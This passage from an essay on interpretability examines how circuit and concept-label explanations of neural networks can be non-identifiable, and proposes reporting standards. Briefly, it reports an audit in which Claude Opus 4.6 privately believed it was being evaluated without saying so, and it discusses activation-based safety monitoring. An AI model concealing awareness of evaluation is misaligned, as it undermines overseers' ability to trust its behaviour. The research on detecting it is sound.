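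In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Ajay Mahale measured how such choices affect the circuits found in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the measure of quality, the way of switching components off, and the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. This gave 15,840 combinations, or specifications, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

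A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of a high-risk system's general logic. Each claim gave the part of the network that contributes most (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the circuit spreads. Mahale counted how often two specifications led to different claims:

| Comparison | Pairs with different claims |
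|---|---|
| all specifications | 73.2% |
| specifications with the same measure of quality | 59.4% |
| all specifications, with circuit size removed from the claim | 57.3% |
| circuits with the same number of connections, size removed | 27.1% |
| random circuits, under the same conditions as the previous row | 38.2% |

The most common claim, reached by 41% of the specifications, was that the behaviour is spread widely, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, reached by 28%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in the late layers. An auditor who received both claims would have good reason to distrust them.

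The 27.1% figure averages over very different cases. About 40% of the same-size pairs are circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and these pairs always led to the same claim. Among the remaining pairs, the claims differed about 45% of the time.

However, not all of this disagreement is non-identifiability, because the circuits did not fit equally well. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51% for the smallest circuits (guessing between two names would give 50%) to 95% for the largest. A third of the specifications produced circuits with only ten connections, so many of the conflicting claims probably come from circuits that explain the behaviour badly. A researcher who rejected these circuits first would have fewer explanations to report.

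The study has other limitations. More than half of the specifications produced no circuit, and a single quality measure accounts for 52% of those that did. The study covers only one model and one task, though Mahale has planned a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m.

Mahale proposes that a company should file a claim only if a large enough share of the defensible specifications supports it. The loosest standard considered is 80%. This rule would expose claims that depend on one analyst's preferences, but not aliasing if every analyst used the same data.

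### Naming the question and the assumptions

Several proposals would have researchers describe the limits of their evidence in a standard form. Joshi and colleagues, in their paper on causality, ask for three things:

- The estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question. For the train unit, this could be the unit's average response to a train when the presence of tracks stays fixed.
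- The intervention class, meaning the changes the researcher can make. This might include editing objects in photographs but not changing activations.
- The equivalence class, which contains the explanations that the resulting evidence can't tell apart. For a label, this is the explanation set.

The main concern is that researchers often describe one kind of evidence in words that suit a stronger kind. If activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can report that effect for the tested prompts. This doesn't show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, since changing others might have the same effect.

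Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers, comparing the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" with the methods used to support each claim. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. The researchers call these gaps potential because a verb may be a convention that readers in the field don't take literally.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose requiring a section on these assumptions in every paper that makes causal claims. The abstract would state that the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. The main text would number the assumptions and give the evidence for each, along with a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption is false, or a description of a finding that would count against it. Finally, the paper would discuss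 how its conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

For the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every pathway for the task and that swapping activations does not switch on a dormant pathway. A large effect on the output does not establish either assumption.

Lin and Liu support their proposal with an audit of ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim requires. One person coded the papers, which were chosen deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

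They also report that two people coded 30 papers and found no dedicated section in any of them. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed any such section in the main text. They also agreed only weakly about whether the papers disclosed assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence that such sections are missing therefore comes mainly from the ten papers.

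One objection is that these sections would soon turn into boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should be told to look for real assumptions and tests. Asking for numbers may be a stronger safeguard, because an author can copy the sentence "we assume that the concepts are distinguishable" from one paper to the next but has to count the discordant inputs in each paper's data.

### Claims that every remaining explanation supports

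Researchers can make useful predictions without choosing between explanations. Suppose the tests have ruled out everything except "train" and "train and tracks". Under both explanations, the unit should be on for photographs of trains on tracks and off for photographs without a train. If one of the two explanations is true, a researcher can report these predictions with confidence and add that the unit's response to a train without tracks is unknown.

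Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure. It starts from all the candidates that fit the observations, then repeats three steps:

1. Find an intervention, within a cost limit, on which at least two remaining candidates disagree.
2. Carry it out on the real system.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.

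The procedure stops when all remaining candidate explanations make the same predictions for every permitted intervention within the limit. If the original list included the true explanation, it is still among the candidates, so their shared predictions are correct. Their predictions may still differ for interventions beyond the limit.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that read images of three coloured digits, where each digit's colour was correlated with its size. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when a single digit was edited, their answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as colour-based labels did. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish how each network would respond to every permitted edit.

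The guarantee fails if the true explanation is missing from the list, and the procedure may not reveal this. In one test, the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, so the guarantees about interventions on that unit could be false. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these guarantees as wrong. A report should therefore include some tests that the researcher chose without considering the candidates.

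Averaging the remaining explanations can produce one that matches none of them. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) shows this with models that classify tissue samples by gene activity. Researchers in this field often average each gene's importance over many models and publish the top 50. Bensmail reconstructed one published workflow and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. The closest of these models shared only 23 genes with the averaged list, so the list did not describe any model that had been tested. Similarly, a report that the train unit responds half to trains and half to tracks would match none of the candidate explanations.

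Bensmail also describes an alternative from Laberge and colleagues, who keep only the statements about importance that hold for every sufficiently accurate model. This avoids inventing an explanation, but it may leave very little to report. None of the 50 genes on the averaged list appeared in the lists of all 20 refitted models.

### Descriptions generated from activations

Newer tools describe activations in free text instead of choosing from a list of concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, but the descriptions still became more informative as it progressed. In an audit of Claude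 Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and other methods supported these findings.

Correlated concepts could be confused here too. If trains and tracks almost always occur together in the training text, the second model can rebuild an activation about equally well from a description that mentions either, so the correct word earns little extra reward. The reader sees a fluent sentence about tracks, with no sign that one about trains would have worked about as well.

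In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards safety work with nearer-term benefits, partly because advanced models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. If a monitor relied on generated descriptions, any ambiguity in them would make its results ambiguous too, so it seems sensible to treat each description as a candidate explanation and test it on discordant inputs.

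### A model report

The following report describes the unit that is on for exactly the 200 photographs with a train. The last column shows how the report would change without the 20 discordant photographs.

| | All 1,000 photographs | Without the discordant photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which photographs activate the unit? | Which photographs activate the unit? |
| Candidates considered | "train", "tracks", "train and tracks", "train or tracks" | "train", "tracks", "train and tracks", "train or tracks" |
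| Discordant inputs | 10 with only a train, 10 with only tracks | none |
| Tests run | The unit is on for all 10 photographs with only a train and off for all 10 with only tracks. | All four candidates have an IoU of 1. No test separates them. |
| Candidates kept | "train" | all four |
| Claim licensed | In photographs from this source, the unit is on when there is a train, usually even without tracks. | The unit is on for trains on tracks and off when neither is present. Its response to either one alone is unknown. |
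| Test that would decide | Rows of lorries or shipping containers, to check for a response to long rows of boxes | A train without tracks, and tracks without a train |

The first claim includes the word "usually" because, even if the unit is on for all ten photographs, the true share could plausibly be as low as 74% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The choice between the candidates depends entirely on the 20 discordant photographs, so the researcher should also check their labels by hand.

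The list of candidates is also an assumption. "Train" is the only one left in the first column, but nobody labelled long rows of boxes, which most trains contain. The final row therefore includes a test even though only one candidate remains.

If the unit is as consistent as it appears, two photographs would be enough to decide between the candidates in the second column, which makes the row useful to a reader who wants to continue the work. Neither column covers what later layers do with the unit. A claim about that would need its own question and candidates, along with results from activation swaps.

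### Are long explanation sets useful?

A list of possible explanations may not help a reader who wants to know what a unit does. Four fully aliased concepts leave 16,384 Boolean explanations, and even a tiny network can have tens of thousands of competing circuit explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole class of equally good explanations, but it cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. An explanation with more parts than that may be correct but not help anyone understand the network.

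For concept labels, the objection is mostly about presentation. The 16,384 explanations differ only in how they fill 14 empty cells, so listing those 14 untested combinations describes them all. Most readers need only a few of the combinations. For example, someone who runs a monitor on railway photographs may never encounter a toy train on a carpet.

Many sets are also short to begin with. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, they averaged between one and seven concepts per neuron. For the X-ray neuron, the set might be "lung opacity" and "hospital marking". The two labels together are more useful to a clinician than either alone, because they give the clinician a reason to check the model on patients from another hospital before relying on it.

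The objection is much stronger for circuits. Nobody has a comparably short description of tens of thousands of circuits that use different components, and the circuits may share few or no parts. In that case, printing the whole set would not help, and printing one circuit would make the evidence look more precise than it is. The researcher can still report how many circuits the search found and which predictions they share, and state that the tests did not determine the mechanism.
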